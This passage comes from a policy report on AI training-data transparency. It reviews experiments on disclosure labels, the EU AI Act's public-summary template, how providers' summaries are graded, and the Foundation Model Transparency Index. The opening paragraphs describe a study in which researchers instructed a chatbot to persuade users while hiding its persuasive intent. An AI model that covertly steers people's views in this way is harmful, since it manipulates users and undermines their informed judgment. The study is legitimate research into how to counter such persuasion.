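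In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They instructed it to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. A control group saw no disclosure, a second group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label modeled on the European Union's, and a third saw the same label with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group and 13.1 points in the group that saw only the label, but by only 6.3 points in the group that also saw the instructions.

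Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but it had no effect, probably because 98–99% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. People who had read the instructions thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative. Disclosing only a category of training data, such as "publicly available web text", may well have as little effect as the label, because it tells most readers something they had already assumed.

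Even a general warning can make a chatbot less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with chatbots that tried to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasize one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). In one of the experiments, also telling some participants which position the chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference. Trust in generative AI in general fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be chance.

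This is more encouraging for short notices than anything in the research on classifiers, because the warning did not simply make people warier of AI in general. However, every chatbot in both experiments was trying to persuade. No group read the warning and then talked to a balanced chatbot, so it is unclear whether people became better at spotting one-sided answers or just discounted whatever they heard. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to make people more discerning without making them more skeptical in general.

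The effect may also depend on users believing that somebody is trying to influence them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their result by a theory that people resist persuasion when they recognize it. A model that favors one country because of its training text usually has no persuader behind it, so telling users that it was trained on a great deal of that country's news may not put them on guard the way telling them that a chatbot was instructed to convince them does.

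### Labels on news sources

Labels that rate the credibility of news outlets are perhaps the nearest everyday equivalent of source disclosure, since they tell readers about where a text comes from and leave them to judge it. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested these labels in ordinary browsing. They surveyed 3,337 Americans and randomly encouraged some to install a browser extension that put a rating beside links to news sites. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable outlets, and belief in popular false claims did not fall. The people who had read the most misinformation showed signs of improvement.

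These labels had several advantages over a public statement of training sources. Experts had already turned the facts into a rating, readers saw it while choosing what to click, and another outlet was usually one click away. A domain list has names but no ratings and appears in a separate document, and its reader may have no other assistant to use.

Labels can change opinions in an experiment where people have little other information. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which covered comments with and without logical fallacies, average trust was 3.69 for comments labeled as human, 2.88 for those labeled as AI and 2.71 for those without a label. Judgments of individual items also have strong effects. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants saw headlines that ChatGPT had marked as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or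 inaccurate. Their own ratings followed the marks closely, though their politics influenced how closely. Readers can use a verdict on a claim much more easily than a fact about its origin, but they also have to take the verdict on trust.

### Is disclosure to the public worth requiring?

These results are consistent with the argument of *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), in which the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring one party to inform another, from mortgage papers to medical consent forms, routinely fail. Such a law works only if lawmakers require the right facts, the company presents them well, and people read them, understand them and use them in a decision, and at least one of these steps usually fails. Even a good disclosure competes for attention with all the others people receive. Simpler forms don't solve the problem, in their view, because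 the subjects are complicated. Lawmakers keep adding requirements anyway, since these cost the government little and look like action. They think people facing an unfamiliar choice mostly want advice, and that data is a poor substitute.

This argument applies well to training data. The facts are technical and far removed from any one answer, and most users never asked for them. The experiments also suggest that a disclosure can have a worse result than being ignored, because some participants who paid attention to accurate facts ended up trusting a bad system more.

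But the argument against disclosure is about how governments usually practice it, and some disclosures do work. The restaurant grades that Fung and colleagues praise give customers advice at the door. Telling participants a chatbot's instructions halved its influence on them, even though they had only a few moments to take the instructions in. Defenders of disclosure can reasonably say that most experiments have tested poor designs, and that clearer presentation, better timing or a warning tied to the question could do more.

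*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* found that people who better understood the charts of a biased model saw more bias in it and, as a result, trusted it less. Penn State reports that a tool that coached people while they wrote requests for AI images made them more aware of bias, but it also annoyed them, and some felt scolded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of a disclosure may wear off as people get used to it, which is close to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about competing disclosures.

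When users get information about a particular answer, they don't have to work out what facts about a whole dataset mean for that answer. The skin cancer program in Ventura and colleagues' experiment came with a score for how closely each photograph resembled its training data. One design in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) adds a sentence to a chatbot's answer, for example that few sources give the same instructions and the user should check them elsewhere. Other tools trace an answer to passages in the training text. But links to sources may reassure users who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and those who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less.

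When somebody asks about a border dispute, the model's answer might come with a warning about slant, such as "In tests, this model took country A's side on 70 of 100 questions about this dispute." The loan experiment suggests that the warning should also identify which claims in the answer the slant affects, because participants changed their decisions only when they could see the bias in each case. A provider or an auditor could write most of this warning from an audit of the model's outputs, and would need facts about training sources mainly to decide which disputes to test.

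## What the EU's public summary asks for

An auditor deciding which disputes to test would want to know whose writing a model learned from, and the summary of training data required by Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act might show this. Since August 2025, providers have had to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary for every general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) they offer in the EU, including models they give away under open licenses. They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

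In Recital 107 of the Act's explanatory preamble, the lawmakers call for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and that helps people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. The summary should also respect trade secrets. As an example, they suggest that providers list their main data collections and describe the rest in a narrative.

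The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. It consists of a six-page form and a notice of 34 numbered paragraphs. The AI Office had received more than 430 responses to a consultation in 2024 and comments from 111 organizations and experts on its first draft. The last stage of drafting was closed to the public, however, so outsiders can't tell why the form includes some fields and omits other plausible ones, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

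### Whom the summary should help

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) names several groups that the summary should help. The first is copyright owners, who need to know what providers trained on before they can defend their rights. The notice also names people whose personal data may be in the training text, and adds that consumer rights "may also be relevant". Companies that build a model into their own products should be able to assess how diverse the data is and guard against discrimination or the neglect of some languages and cultures. Researchers should be able to evaluate a model's limitations and possible harms. The Commission also hopes for fairer markets, in which companies can find out whether a provider trained its model on the output of their own models.

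The list does not include helping people judge how far to trust a model's answers. Paragraph 10, on companies that build on a model, and paragraph 11, on researchers, come closest. A company that learned that most of the news in a model's training data came from one region could audit the model for slant before putting it into a product, and a researcher could run the same audit and publish the result.

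The aims also determined how much detail the Commission demanded. According to paragraph 18, it asked for specifics only where people need them to exercise a right under EU law. Copyright and data protection law give people rights they can enforce, but there is no obvious legal remedy when a chatbot favors one side of a border dispute. An auditor therefore has to rely on details that the Commission chose mostly for other readers.

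### What providers must fill in

The first section of the form identifies the provider and the model and describes the training data as a whole. For each modality (kind of content, such as text or video), the provider ticks one of three size ranges. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so a model trained on 2 billion tokens falls in the same range as one trained on 9 trillion.

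The provider also describes the types of content, such as press publications or social media comments, the languages, and the latest date of collection. It should mention national, regional or demographic features of the data, but only where this information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. This field is one of the most useful for someone looking for slant, though a provider can leave it nearly empty more easily than most.

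The second section covers the data sources. To see how much it would reveal, suppose a large provider trains a text model on 8 trillion tokens, some of them from the state news agency of country A, which has a border dispute with its neighbor.

| Source | Tokens | What the provider must publish about it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots, after filtering | 5,000 billion | Name, link and general approach to selecting part of the archive |
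| Public collection of computer code | 380 billion | Name and link |
| Public archive of the state agency's articles | 120 billion | A general description, without a name |
| Newspaper archives licensed from publishers | 200 billion | That it has such licenses and that they cover text |
| The provider's own crawl of 1 million domains | 2,000 billion | Names and behavior of its crawlers, dates, a description of the content and types of site, and 100,000 domain names |
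| Conversations with users | 200 billion | That it used them, and which of its services they came from |
| Text generated by another company's model | 100 billion | The name of that model |
| Answers that hired people wrote or rated | Under 1 billion | A description in the provider's own words |

The provider does not have to publish anything in the middle column. Readers would see only a tick in the box for 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

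**Public datasets.** A provider must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data it used in that modality, measured after filtering. At most 33 text datasets can exceed that threshold, however many a provider uses. In the example, public text comes to 5.5 trillion tokens, so the threshold is 165 billion and the agency's archive falls below it. The provider could probably describe the archive as just "news text in several languages". Yet the archive, at 1.5% of this model's text, could still be most of the model's training text about the dispute.

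Common Crawl snapshots count as public datasets because a third party compiled them and anyone can download them. The provider's domain list covers only pages that it collected itself or had others collect for it, so the websites in the snapshots don't have to appear there. In the example, this leaves the largest source without any list of websites. A provider that did no crawling of its own would have no domains to list. An auditor who knew which snapshots the provider used could download them and count the websites, but the result would describe the archive before filtering. The form is also unclear about whether 40 snapshots are one dataset or 40. If they were 40 datasets of equal size, each would be 2.5% of the total, and the provider wouldn't have to name any of them. The instructions forbid splitting a dataset to get under the threshold, which suggests that the snapshots count as one.

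The summary asks a provider that crawled the web itself to list the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. For a crawl of one million domains, that is 100,000 names. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so they would list 1,000 for the same crawl. The provider doesn't have to give each domain's share or put the list in order of size. A state agency's website would have the same entry whether it supplied 4 million tokens or 40 billion. Entries take the form example.com, so a platform that hosts thousands of blogs can appear as a single name.

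An auditor could still use such a list to decide what to test. If it contained several of country A's official outlets and none of its neighbor's, the border dispute would be an obvious subject. A missing site is harder to interpret, because it could be among the 900,000 unlisted domains or inside Common Crawl. The Commission recommends that providers tell copyright owners and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used a particular unlisted site. This is voluntary, and an auditor interested in slant might not qualify.

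**Licensed and other private data.** For data licensed from its owners, the provider ticks "yes" and names the modality. The Commission asks for no more because the owners signed the contracts and already know their data was used. That makes sense for protecting copyright, but auditors and users may not know whose data was used. A model whose licensed news all came from one conservative publisher would have the same entry as a model with licenses from publishers across the political spectrum. A provider must name other private datasets if the public already knows about them, and describe the rest in general terms.

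The summary's entry for synthetic data, meaning text that another AI model generated, is one of the more useful ones because the provider has to name the other model if it is a general-purpose one on the market. An auditor can then check whether both models have the same slant.

Providers have to disclose much less about data from hired people. They describe it in a narrative under "other sources", along with items such as scanned books. They don't have to say who wrote or rated the answers, where those people live or what rules they followed. This data is tiny by volume, but it is used in post-training, and Qwen's tilt toward China showed up after that stage.

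In the third section, on data processing, the provider explains how it respected copyright owners' refusals to let their work be mined for data and how it removed illegal content. The Commission states that removing illegal content does not include choosing data to make a model more capable. Providers therefore need not describe their quality filters, although these can change each source's share considerably, as with the university laboratory's news articles. They also need not describe web pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. In a footnote, the Commission acknowledges that such pages may influence answers significantly and invites providers to describe them voluntarily.

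Of the five levels of detail, the form asks for category statements, some named datasets and part of a domain list. It does not ask for composition by share, because paragraph 22 exempts "the exact mix and composition of data sources". An auditor can therefore learn, at best, that a source is present, but not how much it contributed.

### The ingredients and the recipe

One reason the Commission gives for these limits is that Article 53 requires a summary, and a list of every work would go beyond that. It also wanted to reduce the burden on small companies, so it let them list fewer domains. The main reason is trade secrets. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (slides, January 2025) records the positions in the consultation. Providers opposed publishing web addresses, individual works or precise percentages, and warned that too much detail could create security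 weaknesses or help competitors. Copyright owners and campaign groups wanted every work disclosed. The Office's compromise was to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

An auditor looking for slant needs to know each source's share of the training data. The summary's list of domains need not even be ordered by share, whereas the ingredient list on a European food package is in descending order of weight.

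The same slides contain an earlier draft of the form, which was more demanding in most respects.

| | Draft, January 2025 | Final form, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | A number for each modality, overall and for each kind of source | One of three ranges for each modality, all sources together |
| Public datasets to name | Those above 5% | Those above 3% |
| Domains to list | Top 10% for each modality | Top 10% "in a representative manner across all modalities" |
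| Content removed | Whatever the provider considers unwanted | Illegal content |

The lower threshold for naming datasets is an improvement, but the change in the first row is the greatest loss for anyone looking for slant. Under the draft, readers of the invented provider's summary could have worked out that 69% of its text came from public datasets, 25% from its own crawl and 2.5% from licensed newspapers. Those shares would not have exposed the state agency, but they would have shown readers which part of the summary to examine first. The change in the last row is also a loss, because under the draft a provider that had removed certain political material as unwanted would have had to say so.

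Open Future, a European think tank that had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on an alternative template, objected to most of these changes. In its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso credits the Commission with covering every stage of training and recognizing interests beyond copyright, but argues that strong industry lobbying led it to water down the details. Because providers need to give only "general descriptions" of how they process data, she expects boilerplate. A company could write that it had "implemented appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms" and technically comply, while researchers studying gender bias would not learn whether it had filtered the data for balance.

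The European Federation of Journalists criticized the template for revealing only the top 10% of scraped domains. The European Parliament went further in its nonbinding resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which called for an itemized list of every copyrighted work used in training and asserted that merely naming other people's content reveals no trade secret under EU law. Parliament's concern was payment for authors, but such a list would also let an auditor count how many articles each newspaper had supplied. Nils Rauer of the law firm Pinsent Masons, however, noted that a summary takes money and staff, and warned against misusing the template to demand too much detail.

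People disagree about how much a fuller list would reveal. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Warso and Paul Keller argue that all the major providers pretrain on more or less the same public web, so their domain lists would be nearly identical and expose no meaningful secret. If they are right, the trade-secret case against domain lists is weak, but the lists would also be of little use for comparing models. Nearly identical lists could not explain why one model favors country A and another doesn't. The explanation would have to be in the proportions, the filters or the post-training data, which providers most want to keep private and the form largely leaves out.

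### How to count the top 10%

Two weeks after the template appeared, *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether the domain list should cover the top 10% for each modality, such as text or images, or the top 10% across all modalities. It was also unclear how to measure the size of the content. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* lists file size and number of tokens among the possible measures.

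Counting text and image sites together instead of separately could change the list completely. Suppose a provider crawls 900,000 sites for text and 100,000 different sites for images. If it lists the top 10% of each group, the list has 90,000 text sites and 10,000 image sites. If it instead ranks all the sites together by file size and lists the top 100,000, image sites could in the extreme case take every place, because images take up far more storage than text. No newspaper would then appear. Open Future worries about the opposite result, in which large text sites crowd out the sources of images and video. The Commission's phrase "in a representative manner" presumably rules out both extremes, but providers still choose the method and can pick the one that reveals least.

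Bertuzzi reported that the European Commission was preparing further guidance. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the template repeats the phrase "top 10% of all domains" but doesn't answer either question, and it calls the template the "sole guidance" for the summaries.

### Dates, fines and revision

Providers must publish the summary for models that reach the EU market on or after 2 August 2025. It must appear by the time of release, on the provider's website and wherever the provider distributes the model. Providers who train a model further on data that changes the summary's content must update the summary, normally at six-month intervals. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027 to publish it. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same dates for these duties.

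Open Future calls the extra two years a loophole and warns that providers might present new models as updates of old ones to benefit from it. The delay also creates gaps in newer summaries. A company that adapts an existing model reports only the data it added and links to the original model's summary. If the original dates from before August 2025, that summary may not exist until 2027, so readers may see only the added data.

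The AI Office could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can demand corrections and fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used particular works.

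In paragraph 34, the Commission promises to review the template where necessary and says it may do so before enforcement begins. It does not seem to have done so. At the end of May 2026, the Commission's page still offered the version of 24 July 2025. In August, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026), which develops the open Apertus models, filled in a form with the same size ranges. Parliament had asked the Commission in March to keep improving the template and to treat it as a living document.

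Blankvoort and colleagues, who built a scoring system for completed summaries, found that the free-text answers made the summaries hard to compare. The *Recommendations* of the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of them work, include more structured questions about each document's version and history, a fuller guide to what belongs in each field, and a central portal for all the summaries. The Lab also suggests testing the fields on the people meant to use them.

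## What providers have published under the EU rule

For months after the duty began in August 2025, the largest providers did not use the template and kept releasing new models with a paragraph about training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes that Anthropic's report on Claude 4, from earlier in 2025, listed public web pages, private data from other companies, data from labeling services and paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use, and data Anthropic had generated itself. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, released late that year, had a similar list, which included data from its business operations and its own workforce. Open Future had criticized the template as too weak but argued that providers still had no right to ignore it.

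### From five documents to 80

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for completed summaries with search engines and chatbots, then checked model pages, companies' legal pages and technical reports by hand. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found summaries for four models or model families: SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, Bielik from the Polish project SpeakLeash, and an image generator from Bria AI. They also assessed a "Data Summary" Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, because it was laid out much like the template.

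Google and OpenAI told Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, that they were working to understand the requirements. Mistral did not reply. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the European Commission had questioned whether leading companies were complying. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) still accused large developers of evading the requirements.

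Many more providers had published summaries by the time enforcement began on 2 August. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. By early December the number had risen to 80, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, the page where the lab posts its grades. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

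AI Accountability Lab lists another 46 models that, according to its preliminary analysis, should have a summary but don't. Fourteen are Google's, six Anthropic's and four OpenAI's. Anthropic released one of its six, Claude Opus 4.5, on 24 November 2025, nearly four months after the duty began (AI Accountability Lab, *Claude Opus 4.5*).

The true number could be lower or higher than 46. In August the lab noticed that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not need a second summary if Sol is a version of Luna without significant differences, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is. The number could be higher because the lab's lists leave out some providers. In August it named Alibaba and Moonshot among the Chinese companies with notable recent models, but its December lists of published and missing summaries include neither company. Alibaba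 makes Qwen 2.5, which Bladon and Bent found to favor China strongly after post-training, so a summary of one of its newer models would interest anyone looking for slant.

AI Accountability Lab may also have missed some summaries, because they are hard to find. It came across several by accident, on pages that simple searches had not turned up. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from the model's documentation. According to Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset that puts providers' answers side by side, there is no central register. If professional researchers struggle to find the documents, few chatbot users will come across them.

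### How the lab grades a summary

The lab grades each summary separately for transparency and usefulness, using 242 questions listed by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) in *Methodology*. Each field of the template has several questions. For the languages in the training data, for example, they ask whether the provider describes them at all, whether it names them individually and whether it mentions the EU languages among them. The evaluators score each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiply it by a weight from 1 to 25, based on how important they consider the question. They leave out questions that don't apply, such as those about web crawling when the provider did none.

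Most of the questions count toward transparency, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The rest count toward usefulness, which covers whether people can access and understand the information. Because the evaluators cannot see the training data, they assume most entries are true unless something in the summary contradicts them.

The four questions about the list of crawled domains have the highest weight, 25 each. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), AI Accountability Lab's evaluation of one of Anthropic's models, scored the section on crawled data at 24.1% for usefulness. The applicable questions were worth 83 points, with 50 for a domain list that people can open and read, 13 for keeping the description of the crawled content relevant, and 20 for explaining the crawler's purpose and behavior in plain language. Anthropic earned only the last 20. A readable list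 of domains would have raised the score to 84%.

An auditor looking for slant would want the domain list too, but would weight much of the rest differently. The lab is mainly concerned with whether people can exercise their legal rights, which is reasonable because the European Commission presents the summary chiefly as a help to copyright owners. Ten questions about the crawler's behavior, such as whether it respects paywalls and passwords, are worth 100 points together, as much as the domain list. They matter to a publisher who wants to keep the crawler out but hardly help explain why a model favors country A. The size of each public dataset, which is the closest item in the scheme to a share of the training data, is worth only 3 points, and national or regional features of the data are worth 6.

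The usefulness score can be high even when a reader learns almost nothing about slant. Anthropic scored 100% for usefulness on private datasets after writing only that they cover "diverse domains and content types", because the only usefulness question that applied was whether a non-expert could understand the description.

The grades have other limits. The evaluators count optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers who volunteer information, so a summary can lose points without breaking the law. They acknowledge that they chose the weights by their own judgment. For the first five documents, one evaluator scored and a second checked the scores, which tests consistency less well than having two people score separately.

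### The December grades

By December the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. The table gives a selection from AI Accountability Lab.

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria AI | Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
| SpeakLeash | Bielik v3 11B Instruct | B+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
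| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

The lab gave 11 of the 64 summaries a B+ or better for usefulness, and 27 a D+ (40% to just under 50%) or worse. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI got above a C (50% to just under 60%). The best grades went mainly to small companies and public or nonprofit projects, several of which build their models in the open. These developers have less to hide from competitors, and many rely on public datasets that they can name.

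Company size doesn't fully explain the grades. Amazon and NVIDIA got a C+ for usefulness, one grade above Google and two above OpenAI, so a large provider can do somewhat better without obvious harm to its business.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates from 2 September. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is about six weeks older. Both providers used the template and trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

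| Field | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent archives, government resources and "region-specific portals" | Kinds of site, such as math and document-sharing sites, plus the endings .com, .org and .net |
| Common Crawl | Named, without snapshots | Named, without snapshots |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage", EU official languages and others | Seven examples, among them English, Chinese, Basque and Breton |
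| AI models that generated training data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed specialized models | Kinds of model only |
| People who wrote or rated answers | Vendors and "experienced professionals" | No information, though the data includes human or other "preference data" |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether either model learned from country A's state news agency.

OpenAI lists government resources and regional portals, which could include the agency's site, but it doesn't name any governments or regions. Anthropic lists three domain endings that cover so much of the web that almost any provider could have listed the same ones. Neither company mentions news or the press in its summary, although the Commission gives press publications as an example of a type of content. Their training data could still include news, because Common Crawl contains a great deal of it. Neither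 company explains why it left out the domain names that the template asks for.

AI Accountability Lab reported in August that no provider named the specific websites it crawled. It gave the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic does not mention Reddit, though an auditor would want to know how much a model learned from the site because its users are not representative of the public.

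OpenAI's September summary also has no list. The lab that grades the summaries has found 41 more since August. Some of them may include a list, but the lab's December overview gives only their grades. Any that include one probably have high usefulness grades, because a provider that crawled the web would struggle to get an A+ without a list. Other summaries, such as those for Apertus and SmolLM3, have high grades and no list because the provider did no crawling.

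Both companies name Common Crawl as a source, but they don't say which snapshots they used or how they selected pages. The lab considers the failure to identify snapshots a serious gap. For example, if country A's agency had blocked Common Crawl's crawler in 2023, older snapshots would contain its articles and newer ones would not.

Anthropic's summary names some widely spoken languages and a few with less text, which is more than OpenAI's does. But a list of examples doesn't help much with a particular dispute. Neither summary mentions Russian or Ukrainian, so a user interested in how either model treats the war in Ukraine can't learn whether it was trained on more text in one language or the other. Even a complete list would need to give each language's share, because a provider whose training text was 10% Russian and 0.1% Ukrainian could truthfully list both.

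For post-training, OpenAI names three of its earlier models as sources of synthetic data. This is the most useful entry in the two summaries for an auditor, who can test all four models for a shared slant. Anthropic lists only "speech to text models, large language models (LLM), and vision-language models", although the template asks for the models' names.

The summaries reveal even less about the people involved. OpenAI worked with professionals who created examples of office work and similar tasks, but it does not describe their nationalities or instructions. Anthropic mentions prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning (training by reward), but not who or what supplied the preferences. Its much shorter paragraph on the older Claude 4, which preceded the EU rule, did mention labeling services and paid contractors.

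Both models' text training data falls in the top size range, as it does for most large new models. Maynard finds the ranges useful only for separating small or older models from large modern ones. OpenAI gives "approximately March 2013" as the start of its crawling, more than two years before the company existed. The date may refer to data that someone else collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

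OpenAI's summaries also reveal little about how its training data has changed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* describe the public datasets in practically the same words as the summary for GPT-6 Astra, including the sentence about aiming for broad geographic coverage. If GPT-6 Astra turned out to be more slanted than GPT-5.2, comparing these entries would not help explain why. Google publishes one document for a whole family of models, which AI Accountability Lab criticized because models in the same family can be trained in significantly different ways. If two of them differed in slant, the summary would not show any corresponding difference in their training data.

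### What the smaller providers disclose

The summary of the Polish model Bielik is more informative. In an optional comments field, SpeakLeash says that its data draws on Polish and EU legal and administrative websites and includes the Wikipedias in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. An auditor could reasonably infer that the model was trained on a lot of official Polish text and test it on questions where the Polish government has a position. But Bielik is adapted from a Mistral model, so most of its pretraining was on data that Mistral chose.

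Blankvoort and colleagues took points off this summary because it referred readers to research papers for details of the public datasets. That objection is fair for a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her books, but an auditor with time to read the papers would probably prefer them to a tidier, less detailed description.

The same evaluators present the Apertus summary as an example for other providers. The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field, marked the ones that did not apply, and scored 100% for its description of public datasets. An auditor can find the named datasets and search them, which is possible with few commercial models. Of the four providers, only the initiative had replied to the evaluators by the time they wrote their paper. It accepted the criticisms and planned to take them into account in its next summary.

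Bria AI trained its image generator only on licensed material, and the template requires very little detail about such material. Bria's summary could therefore get a top grade for usefulness without helping users find out, for example, whether most of the doctors in the training images were men.

Microsoft's document for Phi-4 comes closest to performative disclosure. Microsoft answered the form's question about whether public data went into the model by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues called this answer neither relevant nor clear and gave the document 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness, though they were not sure that Microsoft had meant it as its official summary. Some of Microsoft's later summaries have a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness.

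### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found them more complicated than the title suggests. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have their documents ready.

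Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft and how they monitor their use. Separately, the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name any companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

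The lab had counted only 20 missing summaries that month, so the Commission must have contacted some companies for other reasons, or companies that the lab had not looked at. According to Virkkunen, the Commission contacted companies because a form was missing or a question had gone unanswered. A provider that had published a vague summary and replied to the Commission would apparently not have been contacted. This approach makes sense for a new regulator, because it is easier to prove that a document is missing than that it is uninformative, but it puts no pressure on providers to name websites.

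If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and after that the company risks a fine for failing to respond. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself.

The number of known summaries doubled between August and December, but enforcement may not be the reason. Providers released many new models in those months, each of which required a summary, and the lab kept searching for summaries. Over the same period, the number of models the lab considered to be missing a summary rose from 20 to 46.

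The later enforcement steps made public concern safety. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In early October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had already reported criticism of the pace and staffing of the Commission's enforcement. AI Accountability Lab describes the investigation into training-data summaries as still under way, and no fine or public order over a summary appears to have followed by early December.

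In the meantime, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other providers' models. Such a company could complain that a vague summary does not let it assess how diverse the data is. The complaint would test whether a provider can answer a question about domain names with "region-specific portals".

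## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a group of American university researchers has scored large AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main foundation models (general-purpose models like those behind chatbots) and published the ranking. The European Commission can fine a provider that discloses too little about its training data, but the researchers rely on publicity. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

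### How the researchers score a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data, computing power and money), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it afterwards. Each indicator comes with notes on what a company must disclose and an example of a sufficient answer. Every sufficient answer earns one point, so disclosing the names of data suppliers counts as much as disclosing terms of use.

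In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Only seven did, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, from public documents, with an AI agent to help search. The rest, among them Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, have no score. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers separately, agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the others by discussion. Companies could then comment, and the corrections and new information they sent added almost 10 points to the average score.

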